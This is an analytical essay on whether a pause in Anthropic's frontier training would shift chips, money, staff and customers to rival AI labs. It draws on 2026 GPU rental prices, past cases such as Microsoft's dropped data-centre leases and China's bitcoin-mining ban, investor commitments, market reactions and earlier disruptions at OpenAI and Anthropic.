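Where the chips went next would depend on their generation. SpaceX has already found Colossus 1 unsuitable for training Grok, so it would probably rent those chips to another company for inference. Its uniform Colossus 2 clusters could go straight into training. If Colossus 1 is still worth $5–6 billion a year, it accounts for only about 15 per cent of what Anthropic will pay from December. Newer chips, which would help a rival's frontier training most, probably account for most of the rest.

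Anthropic has its own reason to stay on SpaceX's machines. When the contract was smaller, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move would cost $3–5 billion in duplicate capacity, rebuilt systems and slower service. A company planning to restart in a year might pay for a few idle months rather than move, but would be unlikely to pay for a whole idle year at $3.1 billion a month.

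### GPU rental prices in 2026

SpaceX's confidence that it could find another tenant rests on the rental market, where prices rose steeply during 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on data from Ornn Data. Since January, rents had risen 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and benefits when demand appears strong, but the upward trend agrees with what the cloud companies reported.

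*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, found that rents for most chips fell in the first quarter and began to recover in April and May. The recovery began at about the time Anthropic took over Colossus 1. That deal should have lowered rents a little, because it put 220,000 underused chips to work and Anthropic no longer had to look for the same capacity elsewhere. Rents rose anyway because demand was growing faster. If Anthropic had instead given up a similar number of chips, other users in that market would probably have taken them, though this can't be tested.

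EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put H100 rental at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53. Customers were paying about a fifth less than the advertised price, so listings exaggerate how tight the market is.

GPU rents could also fall sharply. Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, compared GPUs to airlines because both cost little to run, and warned that prices would go "into freefall" if there were too many GPUs. Rivals still buying compute would benefit.

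### Microsoft's dropped leases

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data-centre leases in the United States for a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later they estimated that it had dropped projects in the United States and Europe totalling about two gigawatts over the previous six months. Microsoft gave up planned buildings and power, so no working chips changed hands.

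Google took over some of the capacity abroad and Meta some of it in the United States, according to the same analysts. Both companies train frontier models. The handover took no more than a few months, and neither the landlords nor the new tenants published a price. Such analysts get much of their information from landlords and brokers, who like to report that space has been leased. The case supports the view that power and sites pass quickly to other large developers, but it can't be used to estimate the share reallocated because TD Cowen did not say how much of the two gigawatts Google and Meta took.

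TD Cowen thought Microsoft had more capacity coming than its forecasts required, partly because it had decided not to support some additional training by OpenAI. Microsoft said it was still on course to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure that year. OpenAI found other suppliers, and in March 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion with CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. The news site Semafor reported that Microsoft had just turned down an option to buy almost the same amount of CoreWeave's capacity. If so, capacity that Microsoft declined went directly to a frontier developer.

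Microsoft seems to have lost the most. It stepped back for a few months because it expected a surplus, but was seeking capacity again within the year. By September 2025 it had agreed to pay Nebius, another small cloud company, $17.4 billion for GPU capacity, and in October it told investors that it was still short of capacity. Anthropic's managers would remember this when deciding whether to give up sites during a pause, which is a good reason to expect them to keep the sites.

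### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make vast numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and whoever solves it earns a fixed reward in new coins. The hash rate, the total number of guesses per second, measures the network's computing power. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining, and within weeks provinces were ordering miners to switch off.

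The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, tracks where mining takes place using the internet addresses of miners who connect to a sample of mining pools, groups that share their rewards. On its figures, China's share of the world's hash rate fell from 46 per cent in April 2021 to zero in July. The worldwide hash rate fell by 38 per cent in June, then rose by about 20 per cent over July and August, recovering about a third of the loss. It reached its previous peak again around the end of the year.

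American miners took the largest part. Their share of the world total rose from about 17 per cent at the end of April to 35 per cent at the end of August, and Kazakhstan's and Russia's shares also grew. Some Chinese owners shipped their machines abroad to wherever they could find electricity, while others stayed and hid. Cambridge's later figures put China back at about a fifth of the total from September 2021, and the researchers suspected that miners had been disguising their locations even while the recorded share was zero.

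Second-hand machines became cheaper as Chinese owners sold theirs, and Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, suspended some sales to slow the fall in prices. Mining also became more profitable for the remaining miners. Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle that miners solve so that solutions come at a steady rate, and in early July it made the puzzle about 28 per cent easier. A machine outside China then earned about 39 per cent more bitcoin for the same work (1/0.72). AI has no such automatic adjustment, but a lab that takes a paused competitor's customers gains in a similar way.

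If the gap closed steadily from 38 per cent to nothing over six months, the world lost about one month of mining at the old level, or somewhat more if the hash rate would otherwise have kept growing. Displaced Chinese machines accounted for only part of the recovery. Manufacturers were also delivering new machines that miners had ordered before the ban, and bitcoin's price roughly doubled between July and November, which would have drawn in more mining anyway.

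The comparison with AI is loose because mining is one of the most portable kinds of computing. It can be done anywhere with power and an internet connection, the machines need not work in sync, and miners need no new software after a move. Recovery still took about half a year. AI chips in a cloud company's data centre could be reassigned faster because they need not travel, but moving a training cluster to another country would take longer and face export controls. The hidden miners are also relevant to a national ban on frontier training. A large training cluster is much harder to conceal than a warehouse of mining machines, but a fall in recorded activity may still not mean that actual activity has fallen.

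### Nvidia's H20 chips

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with less processing power than its best chips so that it would comply with American export rules. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell even this chip. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. The charge was lower than the $5.5 billion maximum it had first warned of because it could reuse some of the materials.

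A customer outside China bought about $650 million of the finished chips in the quarter that ended in July. The sale let Nvidia reverse $180 million, or 4 per cent, of the earlier charge. The US government then agreed to license sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, but the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying, and sales in the following quarter came to only about $50 million. Half a year after the rule changed, Nvidia had sold only a small part of the stock.

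Buyers elsewhere could get faster Nvidia chips, so they had little reason to use scarce space and power on the H20. The chip was also weakest at training, because Nvidia had cut its processing power much more than its memory speed. A shortage of AI chips therefore did not guarantee a buyer for the H20. Nvidia did not have this trouble finding buyers in 2026, when it moved its H200 production capacity to newer chips.

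The two episodes suggest that capacity still in the factory is easy to redirect, while finished chips built for one buyer or market may go to waste. Anthropic's cloud chips are much more useful to others than the H20 was. The H20 is a closer comparison for Anthropic's leased TPUs, which few companies can use, and for any chip it designs for its own models.

### Moving work between Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

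A developer that takes over a cluster of unfamiliar chips must adapt its software before it can train on them. Nvidia GPUs run on a software platform called CUDA, which developers have built on for almost two decades, while TPUs and Trainium chips rely on separate compilers, the programs that turn a model's mathematics into instructions for a chip. The new user has to rewrite the most heavily used operations to run fast on the new hardware. It also has to divide the model among the chips differently, because they differ in memory and in how they are connected. Small differences in rounding can then disrupt a training run, and engineers have to find them while thousands of chips work in step for weeks.

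Serving a finished model is easier than training one, since a small group of chips can answer each request and a fault spoils some answers rather than the whole run. Experienced users still have trouble with it. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that a compiler fault on TPUs had sometimes made Claude miss the most likely next word. It was one of three faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers over several weeks.

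Mint reported that Anthropic told investors its ability to move work among four families of chip "took years and significant investment to build". Patrick Moorhead, a chip analyst quoted there, said switching remains difficult, especially for training, and only the biggest AI companies have the resources for it. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson thought OpenAI probably also works with several kinds of chip, but smaller companies may not find doing so worthwhile.

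If Anthropic paused and gave up Nvidia GPUs, a bank, a university or a start-up could use them the same week, and much of the capacity might go to ordinary work. If it gave up a large block of TPUs or Trainium chips, fewer companies could take them, because those chips are harder to switch to. More of them might stand idle, but any that were reused would be more likely to go to a direct rival, either another frontier developer or the chip's own designer.

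OpenAI's plans bear on how long that barrier will last. In mid-2025 it said it was testing TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale. In 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI intended to buy AI chips from Google and that the two companies had not settled the terms. OpenAI was about to use its own chips and had already agreed to use Amazon's Trainium, so its willingness to add another kind suggests that the shortage had made adapting worthwhile.

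If the purchase goes ahead, OpenAI would be an obvious customer, besides Google, for the leased TPUs that looked hard to place if Anthropic defaulted. The report does not show that OpenAI would train on them. OpenAI might well start by using them to serve customers, which takes less adaptation and would free some of its Nvidia GPUs for training in the meantime. Training a frontier model on TPUs could take OpenAI much longer, perhaps longer than a one-year pause at Anthropic.

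## Where investors' money would go

A rival that took over Anthropic's chips would have to pay for them, so the redirection argument holds only if capital moves as well as compute. Anthropic would keep its cash during a pause, but investors' promises to invest later might lapse, and uncommitted money could go to OpenAI the same week.

### Money that would stay with Anthropic

Anthropic had spent very little of its investors' money before it listed. At the end of June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. By thezvi's reading, its operations brought in about $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

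On 19 November Anthropic became the first frontier developer to sell shares to the public. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), an NPR report, put the price at $83 a share and the total at more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from companies that bought shares privately. The public sale alone raised about $81 billion. The banks running it then used their option to buy more shares, which brought that to $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. About $2 billion of the shares sold belonged to the founders, so Anthropic probably received roughly $117.5 billion from the public and private sales before fees.

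A falling share price doesn't take away cash a company has already raised. Shareholders who want to leave have to find a buyer, and the cash comes from that buyer. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX once owned roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic. Its estate sold the stake to institutional investors in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The sale didn't change how much cash Anthropic had.

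A lower share price makes it slightly more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later. The company has about 18 billion shares, including those it may still have to issue. To raise $20 billion, it would have to issue 182 million new shares at $110 each, or 1 per cent of the company, compared with 263 million at $76, or about 1.5 per cent. Anthropic would be in trouble only if investors stopped buying at any reasonable price. A long slump might do more harm by leading staff, who own many of the shares, to leave for rivals.

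Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reported that Amodei promised on the day of the listing to pace training and "not bend to either business or political pressure". Anyone who bought shares after that had fair warning that the company might pause training, and the price presumably already reflected some chance of a pause. Shareholders who objected could not outvote the founders.

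### Money promised on conditions

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, in instalments that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic has. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing Amazon's quarterly report, says the offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the November listing counts as one, the offer runs until May 2029, so a one-year pause could delay the instalments without cancelling them.

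Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and committed another $20 billion that depends on performance targets, Hindustan Times reported from the prospectus. Google could invest up to $10 billion of that commitment in the private sale alongside the listing. It took part for an undisclosed amount, so between $10 billion and $20 billion of the commitment remains. If a pause made Anthropic miss the targets, Google would keep this money and could spend it on Gemini.

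Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025 (Nolan, 2026, Fortune). Both invested again in November, alongside AMD, Broadcom, Google, TSMC and Micron, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

| Investor | Money put in or committed | Further money that depends on conditions | Interest in rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | Investor in OpenAI; makes Nova |
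| Google | About $23 billion, plus part of the November sale | $10–20 billion | Makes Gemini |
| Microsoft | $5 billion, plus part of the November sale | None reported | Investor in OpenAI; makes MAI |
| Nvidia | $10 billion, plus part of the November sale | None reported | Investor in OpenAI; sells it chips |
| Lenders for the first TPU leases | $34.5 billion | Pay out as equipment arrives | Same arrangers plan to finance OpenAI |

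The lenders in the last row have committed money but not yet paid all of it. According to Hutcheson's study for the research group Epoch AI, a separate company uses the loans to buy the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic, as in the $63 billion deal of October. The lease here lasts five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, and Hutcheson expected them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. If Anthropic persuaded its suppliers to deliver later, the lenders would hold the rest for longer.

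Investors could also lend the money to another lab with little extra work. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe this loan as the first on a platform that they expect to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028, for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A pension fund or insurer that lends through the platform cares much more about steady payments and Broadcom's promise to cover losses than about which lab uses the machines.

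Loans for buildings are harder to redirect. Before construction, project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Most of that money will go into concrete and electrical equipment that stays at the sites. Anthropic's landlord there is Fluidstack, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, so a default could give it use of the building as well as the chance to buy the TPUs inside.

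### Investors with stakes in more than one lab

The largest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic used to be mostly different companies. *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (Asianet Newsable, December 2025) lists Microsoft, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank among OpenAI's backers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's main ones. The list is incomplete, since Microsoft and Nvidia had by then agreed to invest in Anthropic too. In March 2026, Amazon also promised up to $50 billion to OpenAI as part of a $122 billion round, according to *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO* (Free Press Journal). That is more than the $33 billion Amazon has invested in or promised to Anthropic.

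These three could most easily put more money into OpenAI because they already know its managers and finances. But Amazon would also lose a great deal if Anthropic did badly. It owns about 9 per cent of the company and holds notes with a face value of $6.2 billion that could convert into another 1.84 billion shares. At the listing price, those additional shares would be worth about $153 billion and the whole position close to $290 billion, although Amazon's agreement caps its ownership at 12 per cent unless it waives the limit. If Anthropic's share price fell 10 per cent, Amazon would therefore lose about $29 billion on paper, nearly as much as everything it has invested or promised.

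This gives Amazon a strong reason not to cause problems for Anthropic, for example by cutting off its chips. It protects Anthropic much less once a pause has begun. Amazon would already have taken the loss on its shares, and it could recover some of that loss by putting more money into OpenAI if Claude's customers moved there.

### How different investors would respond

Some people invest in Anthropic because they want a share of whatever AI turns out to be worth. A rival would be a natural alternative for them, but in late 2026 there were few direct substitutes on the stock market. OpenAI was not expected to list until 2027, and Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX all did much besides AI. More importantly, when someone buys Alphabet shares on the stock market, the money goes to another shareholder, not to Alphabet. Rivals get new cash from investors only when they issue shares or borrow.

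Index funds, which hold every company in a market roughly in proportion to its value, would hardly respond. The data company Intropic estimated that such funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of 2026. They don't have to sell when a price falls. If Anthropic's value fell, they would put a little less of their customers' new savings into it and a little more into other companies.

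An investor who backed Anthropic's team or its approach might leave AI altogether. When a venture capital fund sells a holding, it usually returns the proceeds to its own investors, who may buy bonds or property. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter invested early in Anthropic, falls between the two types. He called the listing one of the best ways to invest in AI applications, and said his firm had cut back on AI infrastructure. If Anthropic stalled, he would probably look for another company selling AI products before investing in a chipmaker. Nobody has published a breakdown of Anthropic's investors by motive.

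Suppliers have another reason to invest, which is to sell chips and computing. Amazon has invested or promised $33 billion, and Anthropic has committed to buy $110 billion of computing from it, or about $3.30 for every dollar. The ratio is about $2.70 for Google, based on the minimum of $114.5 billion in the October filing, and about $9 for Microsoft, excluding its November investment. Critics call such deals circular because the same companies invest cash in Anthropic and receive cash from it. The announcement of a 2026 funding round on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, also lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five more from Google and Broadcom.

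If Anthropic stopped buying chips, a supplier would have less reason to invest in it and more reason to invest in whoever bought the chips instead. That investment would add little to the redirection, because the chips would have gone to the new buyer anyway. The shortage further weakens the motive to invest, because suppliers can sell their products without financing customers. Three memory makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, also invested in Anthropic during the shortage, perhaps because new factories are due to open from 2027, when buyers could be harder to find. A pause after the shortage ended would push suppliers harder to finance a replacement customer than a pause in 2026.

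### Whether money or chips hold rivals back

Extra money speeds up a rival only if the rival is short of money, and Hutcheson thought frontier labs generally were not. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Broadcom and Google guaranteed part of the debt, which made it cheaper, but some lenders lent without a guarantee.

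Lenders who put in $24 billion with Broadcom's guarantee receive 5.75 per cent, while those who put in $4.5 billion without it receive 8.5 per cent. The guarantee accounts for only part of that gap, because the first group also gets repaid first. Paying the higher rate on the whole $24 billion would cost an extra $660 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers in the year to September 2027. A well-known lab could lose a guarantor and still afford to borrow, if enough lenders were willing to go without one.

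Anthropic's position in 2026 is good evidence that chips were scarcer than money. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the company was short of capacity, and the shortage lasted into October even though Anthropic held $131.7 billion in June. A company with that much money would have bought more computing capacity if it could have got it quickly, though it also needed a reserve to convince suppliers that it could honour its contracts.

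The Information, a technology news site, concluded the opposite after a panel discussion, reporting that capital rather than compute was the main bottleneck. The panellists were executives of the smaller cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which must raise money for equipment before they can rent it out. One gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, a huge sum for companies of their size. Both views may be right about different borrowers. Hutcheson also studied a successful case that was financed while lenders were keen. By November interest rates were rising and investors had become wary of AI debt, so the next large loan may be harder to arrange.

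If chip supply is the limit, the effect of extra money depends on how many buyers get it. Suppose the supply is fixed, everyone spends a set budget on compute, and one developer accounts for a tenth of all spending. If investors give that developer 10 per cent more, the price rises by about 1 per cent and it gets roughly 9 per cent more compute, taken from everybody else. If every buyer gets 10 per cent more, the price rises by 10 per cent and nobody gets more compute. The extra money then passes to chipmakers and data-centre owners, who may use it to build more in later years.

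Money that left Anthropic would probably go to a few rivals. It could help them outbid banks and start-ups for chips, which would increase frontier training even if the total supply of chips did not grow. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute does not go to frontier developers. But the amounts are small compared with the industry's spending. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, so an extra $20 billion for OpenAI would be about 2 per cent of the total.

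A pause could make money matter more, because it might free as much as about $47 billion of Anthropic's computing in a year. OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion in November 2026. Even if it spent all of that on the freed capacity, it could afford less than half of it at the price Anthropic pays. Google or Microsoft could use chips they already own, but would give up the rent on them. The more capacity a pause releases at once, the more likely a rival is to run out of money before it runs out of chips to rent, unless owners cut their prices.

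Rivals could gain more money from customers than from investors. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. If a third of that moved to rivals, they would gain about $23 billion a year, more than OpenAI's funding round, though they would have to spend part of it serving the new customers.

### How markets reacted to bad news in 2026

OpenAI's attempts to raise money in the autumn are the closest example of investors choosing between the two labs. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Days later it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). Earlier reports had mentioned $1.2 trillion, so the safety problems had not led OpenAI to lower its price.

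However, investors had not agreed to that price. In October OpenAI hurried to close the round before Anthropic listed, as the two labs were drawing on increasingly similar investors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*. Some of those investors thought OpenAI wanted to lock up money that would otherwise have gone to Anthropic. On 6 November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the first part of the round. The target had shrunk to $20 billion at most, according to Under30CEO's *OpenAI Valuation Pressure Grows as Its Mega Round Stalls*, which summarises a Financial Times report. One investor with stakes in both companies said OpenAI had lost the most from Anthropic's debut.

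This supports the idea that money moves between the labs. If a successful Anthropic drew funds away from OpenAI, a struggling one would probably leave more for OpenAI. But the effect looks small. OpenAI fell $10 billion short of its first target, and if all of that went to Anthropic, it would be about 9 per cent of what Anthropic raised. The amount that moved could be lower, since companies often ask for more than they expect to get, AI shares were falling at the time, and OpenAI's own safety troubles may have put some investors off.

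Bad news about Anthropic did not clearly help OpenAI either. In early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. OpenAI's valuation dropped over the same weeks, so investors seem to have marked down the whole industry rather than simply swapped one lab for the other. Their reasons seem to have had little to do with either lab's safety. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a CBS News report, lists worries about data-centre debt, a possible crackdown after the American midterm elections and the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

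Trading on the day of the listing shows how easily such evidence misleads. Ya Libnan reported that excitement about Anthropic appeared to be lifting other shares, with the Nasdaq up 1.9 per cent in early trading. By the close the index had fallen 2.3 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, while Anthropic finished 17 per cent above its offer price. An investor could have concluded in the morning that money was moving into AI, and in the afternoon that Anthropic was drawing it away from other companies.

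On 24 November Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 13 per cent, to about $76. They had not shared in the previous day's rally in AI shares, which followed Huang's return to Nvidia. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reports that the cause of the fall was unclear. It quotes Dan Ives, a technology analyst, as saying that investors were adding "risk to other names", which is the switching that the redirection argument predicts. But no new constraint on Anthropic explains the fall, and newly listed shares often drop once the initial excitement fades.

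The one test that looks clean came on 30 November, when Anthropic said it was delaying the training of its next frontier model for safety and security reasons (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. The shares rose from $91.88 to $106.45 that day. Nolan (2026) linked the jump to the news in her headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

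The rise probably had other causes. MarketBeat, whose alerts are computer-generated, also mentions a higher estimate of Anthropic's revenue and a decision to add the company to widely followed share indexes, which obliges some funds to buy. The shares had already climbed 24 per cent from their 25 November low of $73.85 before that day, and they went on to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Economists usually isolate the effect of an announcement by subtracting the movement they would have expected given the share's past relationship with the market, but Anthropic had traded for only six days, too few to estimate that relationship.

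Still, investors did not flee, which suggests that a short delay announced by the company itself costs it little capital. A year without training, or a government ban, might frighten them far more. The announcement is also weak evidence of what rivals would gain, because OpenAI had no public share price, and Alphabet and Microsoft earn so much from other businesses that a six-week delay at Anthropic would hardly move their share prices.

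## What happened when Anthropic or OpenAI was held back

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 was one of several times since 2023 that one of the two leading labs was stopped or slowed. None of these episodes is a clean natural experiment, in which an event affects one company but not similar ones, so that they can be compared afterwards. But their dates are public, and court records, filings and press reports give some idea of where the staff, customers and chips went.

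### The dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day, as did its head of research and several others. The dismissal put in doubt who would run the company and whether its staff would stay. Staff had been arguing about safety for some time, but the board did not order anyone to slow down.

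Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only 10 to 15 minutes before he did. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reconstructed the next few days from documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. By Saturday evening, about 32 hours after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ OpenAI's staff from Monday. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match the pay and unvested shares that employees stood to lose. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced on Sunday night that Microsoft would hire Altman and key colleagues, and the offer soon extended to all OpenAI employees, as Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site, reported from the trial. By then, 745 of the 770 employees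 had threatened to leave unless the board resigned. On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

Nadella later testified that the worst outcome would have been if "all these people leave and they go to our competition". According to Courthouse News, he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from joining Google or xAI or starting their own company. So Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's staff partly because it feared that a rival would hire them first.

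No chips changed hands, and none would have needed to if the staff had gone to Microsoft, because OpenAI already trained its models on Microsoft's machines. According to a May 2026 GeekWire report, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, and had accepted that giving scarce computing to OpenAI would leave less for its own AI teams. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so with the staff it would have had nearly everything it needed to run a frontier lab.

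Cloud partners such as Amazon could not quickly turn extra chips into a frontier model with their own teams. They could gain the missing skill by hiring a constrained lab's researchers, which Microsoft got ready to do in a single weekend.

Hiring Anthropic's staff would cost much more than hiring OpenAI's. OpenAI was planning a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion, so Microsoft's $25 billion was 29 per cent of its value. Anthropic's value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and 29 per cent of that is about $380 billion. No partner would pay so much. But a lasting ban would lower the share price, and a rival might want only a few hundred of the staff.

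Anthropic's employees may also have different motives from OpenAI's, who in 2023 were rebelling against a decision that nearly all of them opposed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) quotes Amodei as saying that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If that is right, a pause the company chose for safety reasons would probably drive fewer of them away than a government ban or a fight among its leaders.

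Microsoft's offer may have mattered more as a threat than as a plan. The board gave way within two days, though the employees' letter and other investors were also pressing it to do so. A lab's board would struggle to impose a restriction that its staff reject if a partner with plenty of chips and money is ready to employ them all. Customers had little time to react. Nadella spent part of the weekend assuring Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, which they did.

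### The federal ban on Claude, February 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon moved to name the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation became formal in March.

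The restriction changed several times as Anthropic fought it in court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked most of it in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. But the Pentagon had also used a separate legal power, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld that use by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was considering its options. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

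OpenAI took over much of the defence work. It hurriedly signed an agreement with the Pentagon hours before the United States went to war with Iran, reportedly without the limits Anthropic had wanted. But the dispute does not explain all of the Pentagon's business with Anthropic's rivals. The Pentagon had already chosen Google's Gemini and then ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and had announced in January that Grok would follow.

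The Pentagon also needed about half a year to replace Claude, even though it wanted to stop using it. American forces used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove it from its systems. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, a military data platform made by the software company Palantir. By comparison, small developers on a marketplace like OpenRouter can change models within days.

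Very little compute was at stake. Anthropic expected to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual revenue from existing and expected defence contracts, about 0.3 per cent of its annualised revenue of $46.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Even the roughly $500 million it had expected from the whole public sector in 2026 would have been about 0.7 per cent of its annualised third-quarter revenue. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on computing for every dollar from paying customers. At that rate, losing $150 million in sales would free about $22 million of computing a year, compared with a computing bill of $18.8 billion for nine months. Anthropic was short of capacity at the time, so it could immediately use those chips for other customers.

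The larger danger was that private customers would follow the government in dropping Claude. On the broadest reading of the order, companies that supply the Pentagon, including all three of Anthropic's main cloud partners, might have had to do so. Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* reported in March on court statements in which Anthropic's executives described the early damage. One partner had switched from Claude to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project, ending expected sales of $100 million or more. A financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract, another customer had paused one worth $15 million, and talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions had run into trouble. More than 100 business customers had asked what the designation meant for them. The executives estimated that the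 government's actions could cost Anthropic several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

They were trying to persuade a judge that the harm was irreparable, so they had reason to estimate high. The next quarter's results show no sign that customers left in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled to $11.6 billion, while OpenAI's rose 18 per cent to $6.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Defeats The Pentagon In Court*. Anthropic's revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute, since demand for Claude's programming tools was growing fast enough to hide a loss of a few hundred million dollars. Lin's order had also removed much of the pressure on private customers by the end of March. Suppliers did not pull back either. Amazon agreed to give Anthropic more capacity in April, when the Pentagon's label was still partly in force.

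The appeals court's reasoning matters for a lab that might pause. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, relations broke down after an Anthropic executive raised concerns about the use of Claude in a mission abroad. The Pentagon and its main contractor then worried that the company might disable its software during an operation. They had come to see Anthropic's willingness to hold back as a product defect. Other customers who cannot tolerate interruptions, such as hospitals and banks, might think the same about a developer that says it may stop for safety reasons, and switch to a rival before any pause began.

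### The export restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had switched off both models for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). American customers lost access too, presumably because the company could not reliably tell which users the rules covered. The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models.

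This was the closest thing yet to a sales ban. It did not restrict training, and it freed the chips that had been running the two models. Nobody has reported what Anthropic did with those chips. The company was still short of capacity, so it probably used them to run older Claude models or for research.

Customers who wanted to stay with Anthropic could go back to an older model, which would have kept much of their spending with the company. Any loss of business is not visible in its quarterly revenue, which rose 47 per cent from the second quarter to about $17 billion in the third. This is weak evidence about the effect of a longer order, because customers would have had more reason to leave as the older models aged and rivals released new ones.

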